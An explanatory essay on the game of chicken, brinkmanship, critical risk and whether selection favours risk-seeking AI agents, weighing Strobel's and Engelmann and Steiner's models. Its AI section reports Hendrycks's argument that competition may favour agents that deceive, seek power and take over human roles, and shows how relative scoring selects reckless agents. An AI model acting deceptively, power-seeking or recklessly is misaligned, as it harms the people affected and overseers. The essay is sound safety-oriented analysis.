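# Chicken, brinkmanship and the selection of risk-seeking AI agents

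## The game of chicken, brinkmanship and attitudes to risk

Chicken is a two-player game in which each player either holds course or gives way, and both suffer their worst outcome if neither gives way. The name comes from a contest in which two drivers speed toward each other on a narrow road and the first to swerve loses face. Political scientists and economists use the game to model standoffs, especially nuclear crises. During the Cold War, the philosopher Bertrand Russell compared the nuclear policies of East and West to the drivers' contest and blamed both sides for playing it. Biologists study the same game under the name hawk-dove.

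The game is relevant to artificial intelligence because developers build AI agents (programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal) partly by keeping whatever scores well, and some of these agents may end up bargaining or competing with one another. In chicken, the player more willing to risk the crash often gets its way, so selection for high scores might gradually favour agents with little aversion to disaster. This may be right, but it combines several ideas that turn out to be distinct when they are expressed in numbers.

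### The running game

Two players, A and B, simultaneously choose whether to go straight or swerve. The table below shows their money payoffs, with A's first in each cell. We call this the running game.

| | B goes straight | B swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes straight** | −4, −4 | 3, 0 |
| **A swerves** | 0, 3 | 1, 1 |

This game is chicken because winning is better than a draw, a draw is better than backing down, and backing down is better than the crash. The payoffs can have any values that keep this order. For example, *Game of Chicken*, a glossary entry from 2006, sets the crash at −100 and all the other payoffs between −1 and 1.

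A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own. The running game has two equilibria in which neither player randomises. In one, A goes straight and B swerves. A's payoff would fall from 3 to 1 if A swerved too, and B's would fall from 0 to −4 if B also went straight, so neither has reason to change. The other equilibrium is the same with the roles reversed. Each player prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves, and the payoffs in the table don't determine which one they will reach.

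There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each player randomises so that the other is indifferent between its moves. Suppose B goes straight with probability q. A then earns an average of −4q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 7q by going straight and 1 − q by swerving. These are equal when q = 1/3. By symmetry, A also goes straight with probability 1/3, so both go straight and crash with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Crashes are rarer when they are more harmful. In the glossary's version, where a crash has a payoff of −100, each driver goes straight one time in a hundred and they collide one time in ten thousand.

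In the mixed equilibrium of the running game, each player earns 2/3 on average, less than the 1 that each would get if both always swerved. If they instead toss a coin that both can see to decide who goes straight, each earns 1.5 on average and they never crash. Neither has a reason to ignore the result, because the player assigned to swerve knows that the other is going straight. Much of the damage in chicken occurs because the players have no such shared signal.

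People are often surprised that, in the mixed equilibrium, B's probability of going straight depends on A's payoffs. This is because that probability has to make A indifferent between going straight and swerving. If A's fear of the crash changes, B's equilibrium behaviour therefore changes.

### Hawk-dove: chicken in a population

The players so far reason about each other, but selection requires only that successful behaviour becomes more common. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price analysed this case in 1973, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* gives the standard version. Two animals contest a resource worth V. A hawk fights until it is injured or its opponent backs down, and a dove retreats as soon as its opponent attacks. When two hawks meet, each is equally likely to win V or lose C through injury, so each averages (V − C)/2. When a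 hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets V and the dove gets 0. Two doves share the resource and get V/2 each. When C is greater than V, this game is chicken, with hawks going straight and doves swerving.

The running game evolves in the same way as a hawk-dove contest with V = 4 and C = 12, though the match is not obvious at first. Selection depends only on the difference between what the two moves earn against a given opponent. Going straight earns 4 less than swerving against a player who goes straight, and 2 more against a player who swerves. Playing hawk rather than dove produces the same differences in the hawk-dove contest.

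The game can also be played in a large population where some agents always go straight, the rest always swerve, and pairs meet at random. If 10% go straight, they average 2.3 and the swervers average 0.9, so the share going straight grows. If half go straight, they average −0.5 and the swervers average 0.5, so the share shrinks. It stops changing at one third, where both kinds average 2/3. One third is also the probability of going straight in the mixed equilibrium, because there too both choices must have the same average payoff.

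The usual mathematical description of the process is the replicator dynamics, in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population's average. With x for the share of straight-goers, the running game gives a rate of change of x(1 − x)(2 − 6x), which is positive below one third and negative above it, so x moves towards one third. SIUE's *A very short intro to evolutionary game theory*, a set of university teaching notes, works through chicken with different payoffs (10, 5, 0 and −10) and also arrives at one third going straight, from any starting mix that includes both kinds. The notes explain that being rare is an advantage. A lone swerver among straight-goers does better than the others because they keep crashing. The notes also state that the result assumes random meetings and a population large enough for chance effects to average out. An AI developer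 comparing a few dozen agents may satisfy neither condition.

Maynard Smith's test for whether a behaviour can last is evolutionary stability, which means that once nearly everyone follows a strategy, no rare newcomer can spread. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a strategy is stable if, against each newcomer, it meets one of two conditions. Either it does better against itself than the newcomer does against it, or the two do equally well against it but it does better against the newcomer than the newcomer does against itself. Always swerving fails because a newcomer that goes straight earns 3 where the residents earn 1. Always going straight fails because the residents earn −4 from each other while a newcomer that swerves earns 0. Going straight one time in three meets the second condition. Every strategy earns 2/3 against it, but it earns −4/3 against players who always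 go straight, who earn −4 from each other, and 5/3 against players who always swerve, who earn 1 from each other.

The calculation is the same whether every agent goes straight with probability one third or a third of the agents always go straight. The difference matters greatly for whether caution survives, because in the second case agents that always swerve coexist with agents that always go straight, and selection removes neither type.

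The outcome changes when there are two populations and each member meets only members of the other. Suppose that both start at the balance of one third and that chance lifts the share of straight-goers in population A to 40%. In population B, going straight now earns 0.2 and swerving earns 0.6, so the share of straight-goers in B falls. That makes going straight safer for members of A, so more of them do it, and the share in B falls further. Eventually A always goes straight and B always swerves. In a single population, extra straight-goers would run into each other, which would limit their growth, but A's straight-goers never meet one another. Agents that a developer trains against one another in a common pool resemble one population, while the agents of two rival firms are more like two if they meet only the other firm's agents.

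A small head start or any visible difference between the roles can decide which side gives way. Among animals, the difference is often ownership, so the holder of a territory fights and the intruder leaves. The reverse convention is just as stable, and in at least one species of spider the occupant leaves when an intruder arrives. An agent may therefore habitually swerve without being especially afraid of crashing.

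### Brinkmanship

In the running example of chicken, a player can only go straight or swerve. Crises between states usually allow degrees of recklessness, and the American economist Thomas Schelling developed the theory of how governments exploit them.

Schelling's problem was that a threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when the war would destroy the side that starts it. His solution was "the deliberate creation of a recognizable risk of war", a risk that the threatener does not fully control (quoted from his best-known book in History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance*). A government that would never choose the disaster can still choose to risk it, by putting forces on alert or sending ships close to the other side's. Both sides then share the danger, and the one that minds it more has the stronger reason to back off. Schelling developed the idea in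 a chapter of *The strategy of conflict* called "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance" (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960). Powell (2009), in *The dynamics of nuclear brinkmanship*, states that no state ever threatens to bring about the disaster on purpose, only to create some risk of it.

In a study of the Cuban missile crisis, Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) explain why a threatener has reason to make a threat no more severe than it needs to be. A threat that works never has to be carried out, but the threat may fail, or the threatened action may happen by accident, and then both sides suffer. Their model of the 1962 crisis suggests that the two governments came very close to the brink.

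All-or-nothing threats have a second weakness. UCSD's *Credible Commitments*, a set of lecture notes, describes the American promise to answer any Soviet attack on Western Europe with everything it had, including nuclear weapons. Such a promise works like a trip wire in that one sets it up and waits. An opponent can wear it down with "salami tactics", steps each too small to set off the threatened response. A risk can be made larger or smaller, so it can be used to answer small steps as well as large ones. Schelling makes the related point that a trip wire itself presents the opponent with a range of probabilities, although people wrongly think of it as simply working or not working.

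Suppose each round in which neither side gives way carries a chance of disaster, 10% in the first round, 20% in the second and 30% in the third. Two players who both hold on through two rounds have run a 28% chance of disaster (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), though neither chose to crash. A player that gives way before the third round avoids that round's 30% risk. The earlier 28% should not affect its decision, because that risk has already passed.

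Researchers still build on this account. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, a 2025 article in the journal *International Organization*, models states that fight a conventional war over an asset while risking accidental escalation to a nuclear exchange.

### Risk aversion and critical risk

How much of such a risk a player will accept depends on what it stands to win and lose, and on its attitude to gambling itself.

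The seventeenth-century mathematicians who developed probability theory, including Pascal, assumed that a gamble is worth its average payoff. An agent that chooses this way is risk-neutral. Most people don't, and the standard way to describe their choices is with a utility function, which assigns each payoff a number for how much the agent values it. The agent then picks the option with the highest average utility. An agent is risk-averse if it would rather receive a gamble's average payoff for certain than take the gamble. This happens when its utility function is concave, meaning that the graph bends downward and each extra unit of money adds less utility than the one before. A risk-seeking agent prefers the gamble, and its graph bends upward.

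In the running game, let the bold agent be risk-neutral, with utility equal to payoff. Let the cautious agent count losses double, so that the disaster has a utility of −8 for it while gains keep their face value. Its utility graph has a slope of 2 below zero and 1 above, and the bend at zero makes it concave. The bold agent is indifferent to a coin toss for 3 or −3, but the cautious agent declines it because its expected utility is −1.5. Economists would call this kind of caution loss aversion. It keeps the arithmetic simple, but it has no effect on gambles that involve only gains.

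Some philosophers doubt that the curve of a utility function fully captures risk aversion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among four major challenges to the view that rational agents maximise expected utility. The curve is enough for the running game, though.

The distinction between utility and material payoff, which is what an agent receives, matters more here. The numbers in a game theorist's table are often utilities that already include the player's attitude to risk. In the running game, the payoffs are money. The cautious agent acts as though a crash cost it 8, but a crash costs it 4, the same as any other agent, and selection depends on that actual cost.

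Suppose either agent is in a standoff with an opponent that is already holding course. If the agent gives way, it gets 0. If it stands firm, it suffers the disaster with probability p and otherwise wins 3. The bold agent values standing firm at 3(1 − p) − 4p, or 3 − 7p, which is above zero when p is below 3/7. The cautious agent values it at 3(1 − p) − 8p, or 3 − 11p, which is above zero when p is below 3/11. An agent's critical risk is the probability of disaster below which it prefers standing firm to giving way. It is about 43% for the bold agent and about 27% for the cautious agent.

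The bold agent's limit is higher than the 1/3 at which a player becomes indifferent in the simultaneous game. This is because swerving in the simultaneous game earns 1 when the opponent also swerves, whereas giving way to an opponent that is holding course earns nothing.

Critical risk also measures how hard an agent is to coerce. A threatener who wants the least dangerous threat that works needs to create a risk of just over 27% to move the cautious agent and just over 43% to move the bold one. (Harsanyi and Selten's rule of risk dominance, which picks between equilibria by comparing what each player would lose by deviating, draws on similar quantities.)

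The bold agent stands firm exactly when doing so gives a higher average material payoff, so it is not risk-seeking. A risk-seeking agent might count losses at half, so that it values the disaster at −2. Its critical risk is then 3/5. It will therefore stand firm at an even chance of disaster, even though doing so loses half a unit on average. An argument that selection favours agents less cautious than the cautious one doesn't by itself show that selection favours risk-seeking agents.

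*The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960), written at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, uses the term critical risk for a different game from chicken. Each superpower either waits or launches a surprise attack, and the critical risk is the probability of an American attack at which Soviet leaders would be indifferent between waiting and attacking first. It equals the loss from attacking first, compared with peace, divided by the loss from being attacked first. For example, with invented payoffs of 0 for peace, −20 for attacking first and −100 for being attacked first, the critical risk is 20%. Leaders in this game attack when they think the risk is above the threshold, whereas players in chicken retreat. In both games the threshold is a ratio of differences between payoffs.

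Ellsberg mainly used the critical risk to show how weapons can change it. Missiles that can survive a surprise attack make attacking first less attractive, and if they bring its value down to −80, the critical risk rises to 80%. Vulnerable missiles in Europe would lower the critical risk for Soviet leaders, because they would add little to the punishment for a surprise Soviet attack but make an American one much worse to suffer. Soviet leaders would then need less certainty of an American attack before launching their own. The players' temperaments stay the same in this example, so a high or low critical risk may reflect the stakes as easily as a player's character.

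### Courage, overconfidence and commitment

Standing firm can have causes other than the taste for risk that observers tend to infer, and selection might treat agents quite differently depending on the cause.

Courage in the ordinary sense is acting on one's judgement in spite of fear, and either move in chicken can take courage. A leader who backs down in front of a jeering public may need more of it than one who presses on.

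An overconfident agent underestimates the probability of disaster, whatever its attitude to risk. Suppose the cautious agent believes the risk is 20% when it is really 50%. It stands firm, since 20% is below its limit of 27%, and loses half a unit on average. The bold agent, with a correct estimate, would have given way. Better information would stop the cautious agent from acting recklessly without changing its preferences.

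Commitment is harder to tell apart from boldness, because it is often deliberate. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the opponent must swerve to avoid a crash, however timid the driver was before. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) lists this among four ways to make plausible a threat that would hurt the threatener to carry out: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up a forfeit, making the victim unsure of what would be rational, and appearing or being irrational. Even a small forfeit can have a large effect. Suppose the cautious agent promises to pay 1 if it ever gives way. Giving way now feels like −2, and standing firm is better as long as 3 − 11p exceeds −2, which raises the agent's critical risk from 27% to 5/11, or 45%. The cautious agent is now slightly harder to coerce than the bold one, although its attitude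 to risk has not changed.

Commitment is risky because both drivers may throw away their steering wheels. It also fails if the other side doesn't learn of it in time, as in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, where the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine but delays announcing it.

Suppose two agents differ only in their aversion to risk and face a 35% chance of disaster. The bold agent stands firm and gets 0.55 on average, while the cautious one gives way and gets 0. The bold agent does better here, but it will also meet other bold agents, which are less likely to give way. Does competition, in training or between developers, eventually remove the cautious agents? If only one side adopts caution, does the chance of disaster fall, or does the other side press harder, so that caution protects anyone only when both adopt it?

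## The view that bolder agents win and spread

The argument that competition removes cautious agents rests on two claims. The first is that cautious agents gain less than bold ones. The second is that selection acts on this difference, so bold agents multiply and cautious ones dwindle. Economists have studied the first claim for decades in bargaining theory, where it holds with some exceptions, but far fewer people have studied the second.

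### Why caution costs a bargainer

Bargaining resembles brinkmanship in that both players want to avoid a breakdown but disagree about the terms. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that rational players settle on the deal that maximizes the product of their gains over breakdown, with each gain measured in that player's own utility. Because utilities reflect attitudes to risk, the deal depends on those attitudes too.

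The running game becomes a bargaining problem if the drivers negotiate beforehand over how often each will go straight while the other swerves. They are dividing an average payoff of 3, and they crash if the talks fail. Under Nash's formula, they should choose the split that gives the largest product of their gains over the crash. Two bold agents settle on 1.5 each, so each gains 5.5. If a cautious agent, for which a crash feels like −8, replaces one of them, an even split gives a product of 5.5 × 9.5, or about 52. The product is highest, at 7 × 8 = 56, when the bold agent takes the whole 3, so by this formula the cautious agent should give way every time.

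The formula doesn't explain why self-interested players would reach the outcome it picks. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, gave a reason by analysing players who take turns making offers, either because they are impatient to settle or because talks may break down. Each version of the model has only one equilibrium in which every threat to refuse is credible, and this equilibrium approaches Nash's solution as the pressure to settle shrinks towards zero. In the breakdown version, each proposer offers the other player exactly what that player would get on average by refusing, a condition set out by Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*.

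If every refusal in the running game carries a 10% chance of a crash, a bold agent answering another bold agent's offer accepts as little as 1.21. Refusing would give it a 90% chance of making the next offer and keeping 1.79, and a 10% chance of losing 4, which averages 1.21. A cautious agent answering a bold one accepts even an offer of 0. If it refused, its own offer would have to leave the bold agent 2.3, and a 90% chance of keeping the remaining 0.7 isn't worth a 10% chance of a crash that feels like −8 to it. In *The Effects of Risk Preferences in Mixed-Strategy Equilibria of 2×2 Games*, Engelmann and Steiner (2006) note that risk aversion weakens a bargainer because it makes the prospect of no agreement more threatening.

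Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, call this result "highly fragile", though it is one of the most frequently quoted in bargaining theory. They show that risk aversion weakens a bargainer only when it applies to gambles that might end in breakdown or something about as bad. A player can be more averse than another to every other kind of gamble and still be the tougher bargainer against all opponents. The cautious agent in the running example has the harmful kind of aversion because it fears the crash itself. If failed talks left both players at 0, it would get its full 1.5.

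The result also depends on how people weigh risks. *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes* (Volij and Winter, 2002) replaces expected utility with the economist Menahem Yaari's theory, in which attitudes to risk work through the weights that people give to probabilities. Risk aversion then affects the bargain only if the players are risk lovers. In the economist Rasmusen's model, toughness raises the chance of breakdown. The player with the bigger share loses more from a breakdown and so has less incentive to be tough, but the more risk-averse player still gets the smaller share.

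All these bargainers reason carefully about each other. In 1993 the economist Peyton Young proposed a model that removed most of this reasoning. *A prospect theory Nash bargaining solution and its stochastic stability* (Sawa, 2021) describes and extends it. Pairs of agents from two large populations meet and state their demands. If the two demands add up to more than is available, both agents get nothing. Each agent picks the best reply to a sample of the other population's past demands, apart from occasional mistakes. In the long run, the custom that best survives the mistakes is Nash's solution, weighted by the size of each population's samples.

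In the running game, mistakes hurt the cautious side because a cautious agent gives in after seeing fewer of them. Suppose the custom is to split 3 evenly, and incompatible demands cause a crash. An agent worried about greedy opponents could ask for 1 instead of 1.5, but it gives up half a unit whenever the opponent isn't greedy. Asking for 1 is worthwhile for the bold agent once more than 1 in 11 of the opponents it has sampled asked for 2, and for the cautious agent once more than 1 in 19 did. In a sample of 100, it takes ten mistaken demands for 2 to move the bold agent and six to move the cautious one. Six occur by chance much more often than ten, so the custom shifts in favour of the bold population.

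Sawa's extension covers the kind of caution used in the running game. His players weigh losses more heavily than gains, measuring both from what they could have had by not bargaining. This loss aversion reduces their share because they fear ending up with nothing. But they also care less about each further unit of gain or loss, so a player whose share is close to that starting point fights hard over small concessions, which can increase its share. Which effect is larger depends on the value of the alternative to bargaining.

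In both Young's model and Sawa's, customs evolve but attitudes to risk stay fixed, so the cautious population remains just as cautious however little it earns. To show that selection removes caution, a model has to let attitudes become more or less common according to how much the agents who hold them earn.

### Which agent wins in chicken

No one makes offers in chicken, so the outcome depends on which of the two equilibria the players reach. Risk dominance, a rule from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, is one way to choose between them. For each equilibrium, the rule multiplies the two players' losses from being the only one to deviate. It selects the equilibrium with the larger product. When a bold agent meets a cautious one in the running game, the losses in utility are as follows.

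| Equilibrium | Bold agent's loss | Cautious agent's loss | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold goes straight, cautious swerves | 3 − 1 = 2 | 0 − (−8) = 8 | 16 |
| Cautious goes straight, bold swerves | 0 − (−4) = 4 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 8 |

The rule therefore favours the equilibrium in which the bold agent wins. It assumes that players start out unsure which equilibrium they are heading for. The bold agent prefers going straight as long as it thinks the chance that its opponent will go straight is below 1/3. For the cautious agent, the threshold is 1/5. If both know this, the cautious agent has good reason to expect the bold agent to go straight, and so to swerve.

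An older rule also predicts that the agent with the lower critical risk backs down. Binmore and colleagues describe a model that Harsanyi adapted from work Frederik Zeuthen published in 1930. Two players have made incompatible demands, and each must concede or hold out. For each player, Zeuthen divided the gain if the other concedes by the loss if neither does, and held that the player with the smaller ratio gives way. The ratio is 3/4 for the bold agent and 3/8 for the cautious one, so the cautious one gives way. These ratios are the critical risks expressed as odds, since odds of 3 to 4 are a probability of 3/7 and odds of 3 to 8 are a probability of 3/11.

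Neither rule follows from self-interest alone. Either agent swerving while the other goes straight is still an equilibrium, so a cautious agent that expected its opponent to swerve would be right to go straight. Harsanyi needed extra principles of rationality to defend Zeuthen's choice, and an AI agent trained by trial and error might never have learned them.

### Strobel's ever bolder population

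The economist Martin Strobel modelled selection acting on attitudes to risk. According to Engelmann and Steiner, his *On the Evolution of Risk Preferences in Chicken Games* (2001) shows that in chicken, a process in which types with higher payoffs grow faster leads to "ever increasing risk loving". Engelmann's *Risk Aversion Pays in the Class of 2×2 Games* (2003) reports the finding in almost the same words. This kind of model follows what economists call the indirect evolutionary approach, in which agents act on their utilities but multiply according to their material payoffs. An attitude that leads agents to misjudge the real stakes can then spread if it changes how opponents behave.

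The running game shows how such a process could work. Suppose that everyone can see everyone else's attitude and that risk dominance settles every match between agents with different attitudes. A bold agent then gets 3 against a cautious one, which gets 0. Suppose also that two agents of the same kind settle their match with a coin toss that both can see, so that each averages 1.5. If a share x of the population is bold, bold agents average 3 − 1.5x and cautious agents average 1.5 − 1.5x. Bold agents average 1.5 more than cautious ones whatever the value of x, so they take over.

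An agent that counts losses at half their value would then beat the bold agents in the same way, because the product is 8 for its victory and 4 for its defeat. It spreads even though it is risk-seeking, and an agent that counts losses at a quarter can then displace it. Every further step towards recklessness brings an advantage. The population gains nothing, since the average payoff stays at 1.5 throughout.

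In Strobel's case, as Engelmann and Steiner describe it, the players settle on one of the two equilibria where neither randomises. Boldness looks best in cases like this, where one player always swerves and the main danger, a crash, never arises. For players who do randomise, Engelmann and Steiner's own result often favours caution.

Agents of the same kind sometimes crash into each other if they have no coin to toss and play the mixed equilibrium instead. Two bold agents then average 2/3, which is still better than the 0 that a cautious agent gets against a bold one, so boldness spreads as before. But if two agents give losses only half their true weight, each goes straight with probability 1/2, and crashes reduce their average to 0. Any more reckless agent averages less than 0 against its own kind, while a milder newcomer that always swerves against it gets exactly 0. Escalation therefore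 stops, but only after agents have become strongly risk-seeking.

### Overconfidence

An agent can also stand firm because it overestimates its chances. In *The evolution of overconfidence* (2011), Dominic Johnson and James Fowler ask whether selection favours this mistake. In their model, two individuals decide whether to claim a resource, each with an imperfect idea of the other's strength. If only one claims it, there is no fight and the claimant gets it. If both do, they fight, both are harmed and the stronger one takes the resource. Johnson and Fowler find that overconfidence spreads as long as the prize is large enough compared with the harm from fighting.

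A hypothetical example shows why the condition matters. An agent would win only one fight in five against an opponent that contests the prize half the time. If the prize is worth 3 and a fight reduces each side's payoff by 1, claiming earns 1.3 on average, because the prize is uncontested half the time. An accurate agent that follows the rule "claim only if stronger" misses this gain, while an overconfident agent gets it. If a fight instead reduces each side's payoff by 4, claiming loses 0.2 on average and the overconfident agent does worse.

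The finding therefore supports the bold side most clearly when conflict does fairly little damage, unlike nuclear war or anything comparable. The contest also differs somewhat from chicken, because one side wins every fight, whereas a crash in chicken ruins both. Sawa mentions a related model by Heller (2014), in which people differ in risk aversion and the overconfident tend to survive.

### When resolve is hidden

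In the risk-dominance calculation, the cautious agent swerves because it knows it faces a bolder one. Real opponents often don't know this. Powell's earlier *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988) models brinkmanship in which each state is unsure how much risk the other will accept. If each knew the other's resolve, the less resolved state would back down at once, and neither would run any risk. When resolve is hidden, a crisis can escalate, and the more resolved side doesn't always prevail.

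This can happen because each side acts on its own resolve and its beliefs about the other's. Suppose holding on for one more round of a crisis carries a 20% risk of disaster. The bold agent should hold on if it thinks the chance that its opponent will give way first is above about 21%, while the cautious agent needs a chance of about 35%. Suppose also that the cautious agent has a fearsome reputation and the bold one has a reputation for folding. The bold agent may then put the chance that its opponent gives way first at 15% and give way itself, while the cautious agent puts it at 40%, holds on and wins despite being less resolved.

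Suppose both agents hold course while the risk of a crash builds up slowly, until one gives way and gets 0 while the other gets 3. Each additional percentage point of risk lowers a bold agent's expected payoff by 0.04, so the agent breaks even by holding on when the opponent has a 1.33% chance of giving way in the meantime. To a cautious agent, the same point of risk feels like a loss of 0.08, so its break-even chance is 2.67%. In equilibrium between two equally bold or equally cautious agents, each gives way at the rate that leaves the other indifferent between holding on and giving way. Two cautious agents therefore crash about 16% of the time, and two bold ones about 27%.

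When a population contains equal numbers of bold and cautious agents, the cautious agents all give way before any bold one does, unless a crash comes first. Bold agents receive an average payoff of 0.67 and cautious ones 0.35. Other mixes give different figures but the same ranking, because an agent gains by staying in while cautious opponents are still dropping out. This supports the view that boldness spreads, even though the agents in this population cannot see each other's attitudes. However, the population's average payoff falls from 0.63 when every agent is cautious to 0 when every agent is bold.

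Selection here pushes the population towards risk neutrality but, unlike in Strobel's model, doesn't go on to favour agents that like risk. Bold opponents give way at a rate that exactly offsets the real expected loss from the risk, so an agent that counts losses at half their real size gains nothing extra by outlasting them. When two such agents meet, each holds on too long and both lose on average.

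The result doesn't depend on how quickly the risk builds up, provided that it does so in small steps. If each step is less dangerous, the players take more steps before someone gives way, and the overall chance of disaster stays the same. Barry Nalebuff's *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence: The Neutrality of Escalation* (1986) reaches a similar conclusion.

The last complication is who meets whom. In *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model*, Osborne studies a similar test of endurance in which the danger is delay. Two people could produce something together, but each demands more than half the output, and production can't start until one accepts the other's terms. Neither knows how risk-averse the other is. The more risk-averse people give in earlier, which fits the view that bolder agents win.

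Whether this benefits their opponents depends on how people are matched. People gain when their potential opponents become more risk-averse if everyone belongs to one population, but lose if members of one population meet only members of another. The loss arises for the same reason as the puzzle in chicken's mixed equilibrium, where one player's behaviour depends on the other's payoffs. More cautious opponents will hold on only if the people they face give way faster. Osborne also finds that when people can choose their opening demands, the less risk-averse can gain by pretending to be more cautious than they are.

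The view that bolder agents win and spread therefore has firmer support within one developer's common training pool, which is loosely like a single population, than between rival firms. Between rivals, one firm's cautious agents might leave the other firm worse off.

### The extension to AI

In their survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Lewis Hammond and colleagues (2025) apply the argument to training. They think it plausible that evolution favoured conflict-prone dispositions in humans, including aggression, vengefulness and risk-seeking, and suggest that competitive training could favour similar ones in AI. They see particular danger where developers select agents on how well they do relative to other agents, or give them opposed goals such as controlling the same limited resource.

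The running example shows the danger of relative scoring. Suppose a developer scores each agent by its own payoff minus its opponent's. Against an opponent that swerves, going straight scores 3 and swerving scores 0. Against an opponent that goes straight, going straight scores 0, because both agents lose equally in the crash, and swerving scores −3. Going straight is better in both cases, so the balance at one third disappears and selection leaves only agents that go straight. Each of them then loses 4 in every match, but the developer's scores don't show this loss. Economists have long conjectured something similar about winner-take-all contests such as patent races, which Dekel and Scotchmer (1999) studied.

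This arithmetic shows that a bad scoring rule can select for reckless behaviour, but not that the surviving agents have acquired a preference for risk that they would carry into other situations. An agent might have learned only that crashes carry no penalty in this contest. Hammond and colleagues' broader claim about dispositions draws on biology and evolutionary game theory, and it is still a conjecture when applied to AI.

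In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues more broadly that AI development meets the conditions for natural selection. These are variation between individuals, some way for traits to carry over to successors, and differences in how well the variants spread. Genes and biological reproduction aren't required. In his account, AI qualifies because many versions exist, developers build new ones from old ones, and the versions that people find most useful get copied. He expects competition between companies and between militaries to favour AI agents that deceive, gain power and take over human roles.

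Hendrycks supports this with conceptual argument and analogies from biology. His three conditions make it credible that selection will act on AI agents, whether or not anyone intends it to, but they don't determine which attitude to risk it will favour. A deceptive or power-hungry agent could be very cautious, and might prefer deception because open confrontation is dangerous. If cautious agents earned more, the same conditions would spread caution.

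## The view that cautious agents hold their own

Engelmann and Steiner prove that in the mixed equilibrium of chicken, a player's average material payoff rises as the player becomes more averse to risk. Their theorem is the strongest argument against the idea that selection favours boldness, but it doesn't apply to players who settle into one of the other two equilibria.

### Why caution can pay

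The theorem, their Proposition 1, covers games with two moves per player in which one player's payoffs come in a particular order. A driver's payoffs in chicken, ranked from winning down to the crash, have this order by definition, so the theorem holds for every version of chicken that has a mixed equilibrium, whatever the exact payoffs.

Going straight has a wider spread of outcomes than swerving, so it appeals less to a player as that player becomes more risk-averse. The mixed equilibrium requires the player to be indifferent between the two moves, so the opponent has to swerve more often to make going straight safer. A player in chicken does better when its opponent swerves, whichever move it makes, so the opponent's extra swerving raises the player's payoff.

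Suppose A is the cautious agent in the running game and B is the bold one. If B goes straight with probability q, A values going straight at 3(1 − q) − 8q = 3 − 11q and swerving at 1 − q. These are equal when q is 1/5, compared with 1/3 if A were bold. A still goes straight with probability 1/3, because it has to leave B indifferent and B's preferences haven't changed. A's actual payoff now averages 1.6 when it goes straight and 0.8 when it swerves. Its overall average rises from 0.67 to 1.07, while B still gets 0.67.

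A fears the crash more than before but goes straight just as often, and its whole gain comes from the change in B's behaviour. Engelmann calls this kind of argument "somewhat perverse", though he adds that it is common for mixed equilibria.

The table below shows the average material payoffs when every pair plays its mixed equilibrium.

| | Against a bold agent | Against a cautious agent |
|---|---|---|
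| **Bold agent gets** | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| **Cautious agent gets** | 1.07 | 0.96 |

Cautious agents earn more than bold ones against either kind of opponent, so they take over the population whatever the starting mix. An agent that gives losses four times their actual weight would then do better still, averaging 1.16 to the cautious agent's 0.89 when the two meet. Engelmann and Steiner conclude that a population facing a constant environment of this kind would evolve "towards ever increasing risk aversion".

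This is the opposite of Strobel's result, in which the population becomes ever bolder. The population's average payoff also rises this time, from 0.67 when every agent is bold to 0.96 when every agent is cautious.

### Whether players would reach the mixed equilibrium

Engelmann and Steiner consider only the mixed equilibrium, so their theorem is compatible with Strobel's result. How the agents in an AI population come to play the game determines which of the two applies to them.

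There is good reason to doubt that A and B would reach the mixed equilibrium after one of them became more cautious. The equilibrium requires B to go straight exactly one time in five, but B has no incentive to choose that probability. When A goes straight a third of the time, B earns the same on average whatever probability it chooses.

Suppose that A and B have both been bold for a long time and each goes straight a third of the time. A then becomes cautious. Until B changes its behaviour, A values going straight at −0.67 and swerving at 0.67, so A swerves every time. B's best reply is to go straight every time, which gives A even more reason to swerve. B ends up with 3 and A with 0. A's caution has lost it the whole payoff that the theorem predicted for it, because each player did what was best for itself at each step.

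The mixed equilibrium is more plausible when nobody can tell in advance who will yield. Osborne's test of endurance, in which two people hold out for better terms while production waits, also has equilibria where everyone on one side gives in immediately. He shows that these disappear if every player has at least a small chance of giving in at the start. In the remaining equilibrium, people hold out for varying lengths of time. However, when some members of one population become more cautious in this equilibrium, their side can benefit, but the gain goes to its bolder members. Members who were already more cautious get nothing extra.

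The theorem also assumes that opponents respond to a player's actual attitude to risk, which they can't do directly if it is hidden. Suppose agents in a single population meet at random and play the running game without knowing each other's attitudes. They all face the same chance that an opponent will go straight, and the threshold is still 1/3 for a bold agent and 1/5 for a cautious one.

If bold agents make up less than a third of the population, they all go straight and earn more than the cautious agents, so they spread. Once they reach a third, going straight and swerving are in their usual balance, so the cautious agents, which always swerve at this point, earn as much as the bold ones. Selection therefore stops favouring boldness while two thirds of the population is still cautious, and after that only chance changes the mix.

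The same calculation shows a limit to recklessness. Agents that count losses at half their value would keep going straight until half of their opponents did too. If they made up more than a third of the population, they would crash into each other too often and earn less than the agents that swerve. Hidden attitudes don't give cautious agents the advantage they have in the theorem, but they do stop risk-seeking agents from taking over.

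### Other games and riskier bargains

Agents rarely play only one game. In 1999, the economists Steffen Huck, Wieland Müller and Martin Strobel simulated selection among agents with different attitudes to risk who played randomly generated two-player games with two moves per player. As Engelmann and Steiner describe it, agents with higher equilibrium payoffs spread more, and risk-averse agents had an advantage. The advantage was especially large in games with only a mixed equilibrium, and its size also depended on the rule for picking an equilibrium when a game had several.

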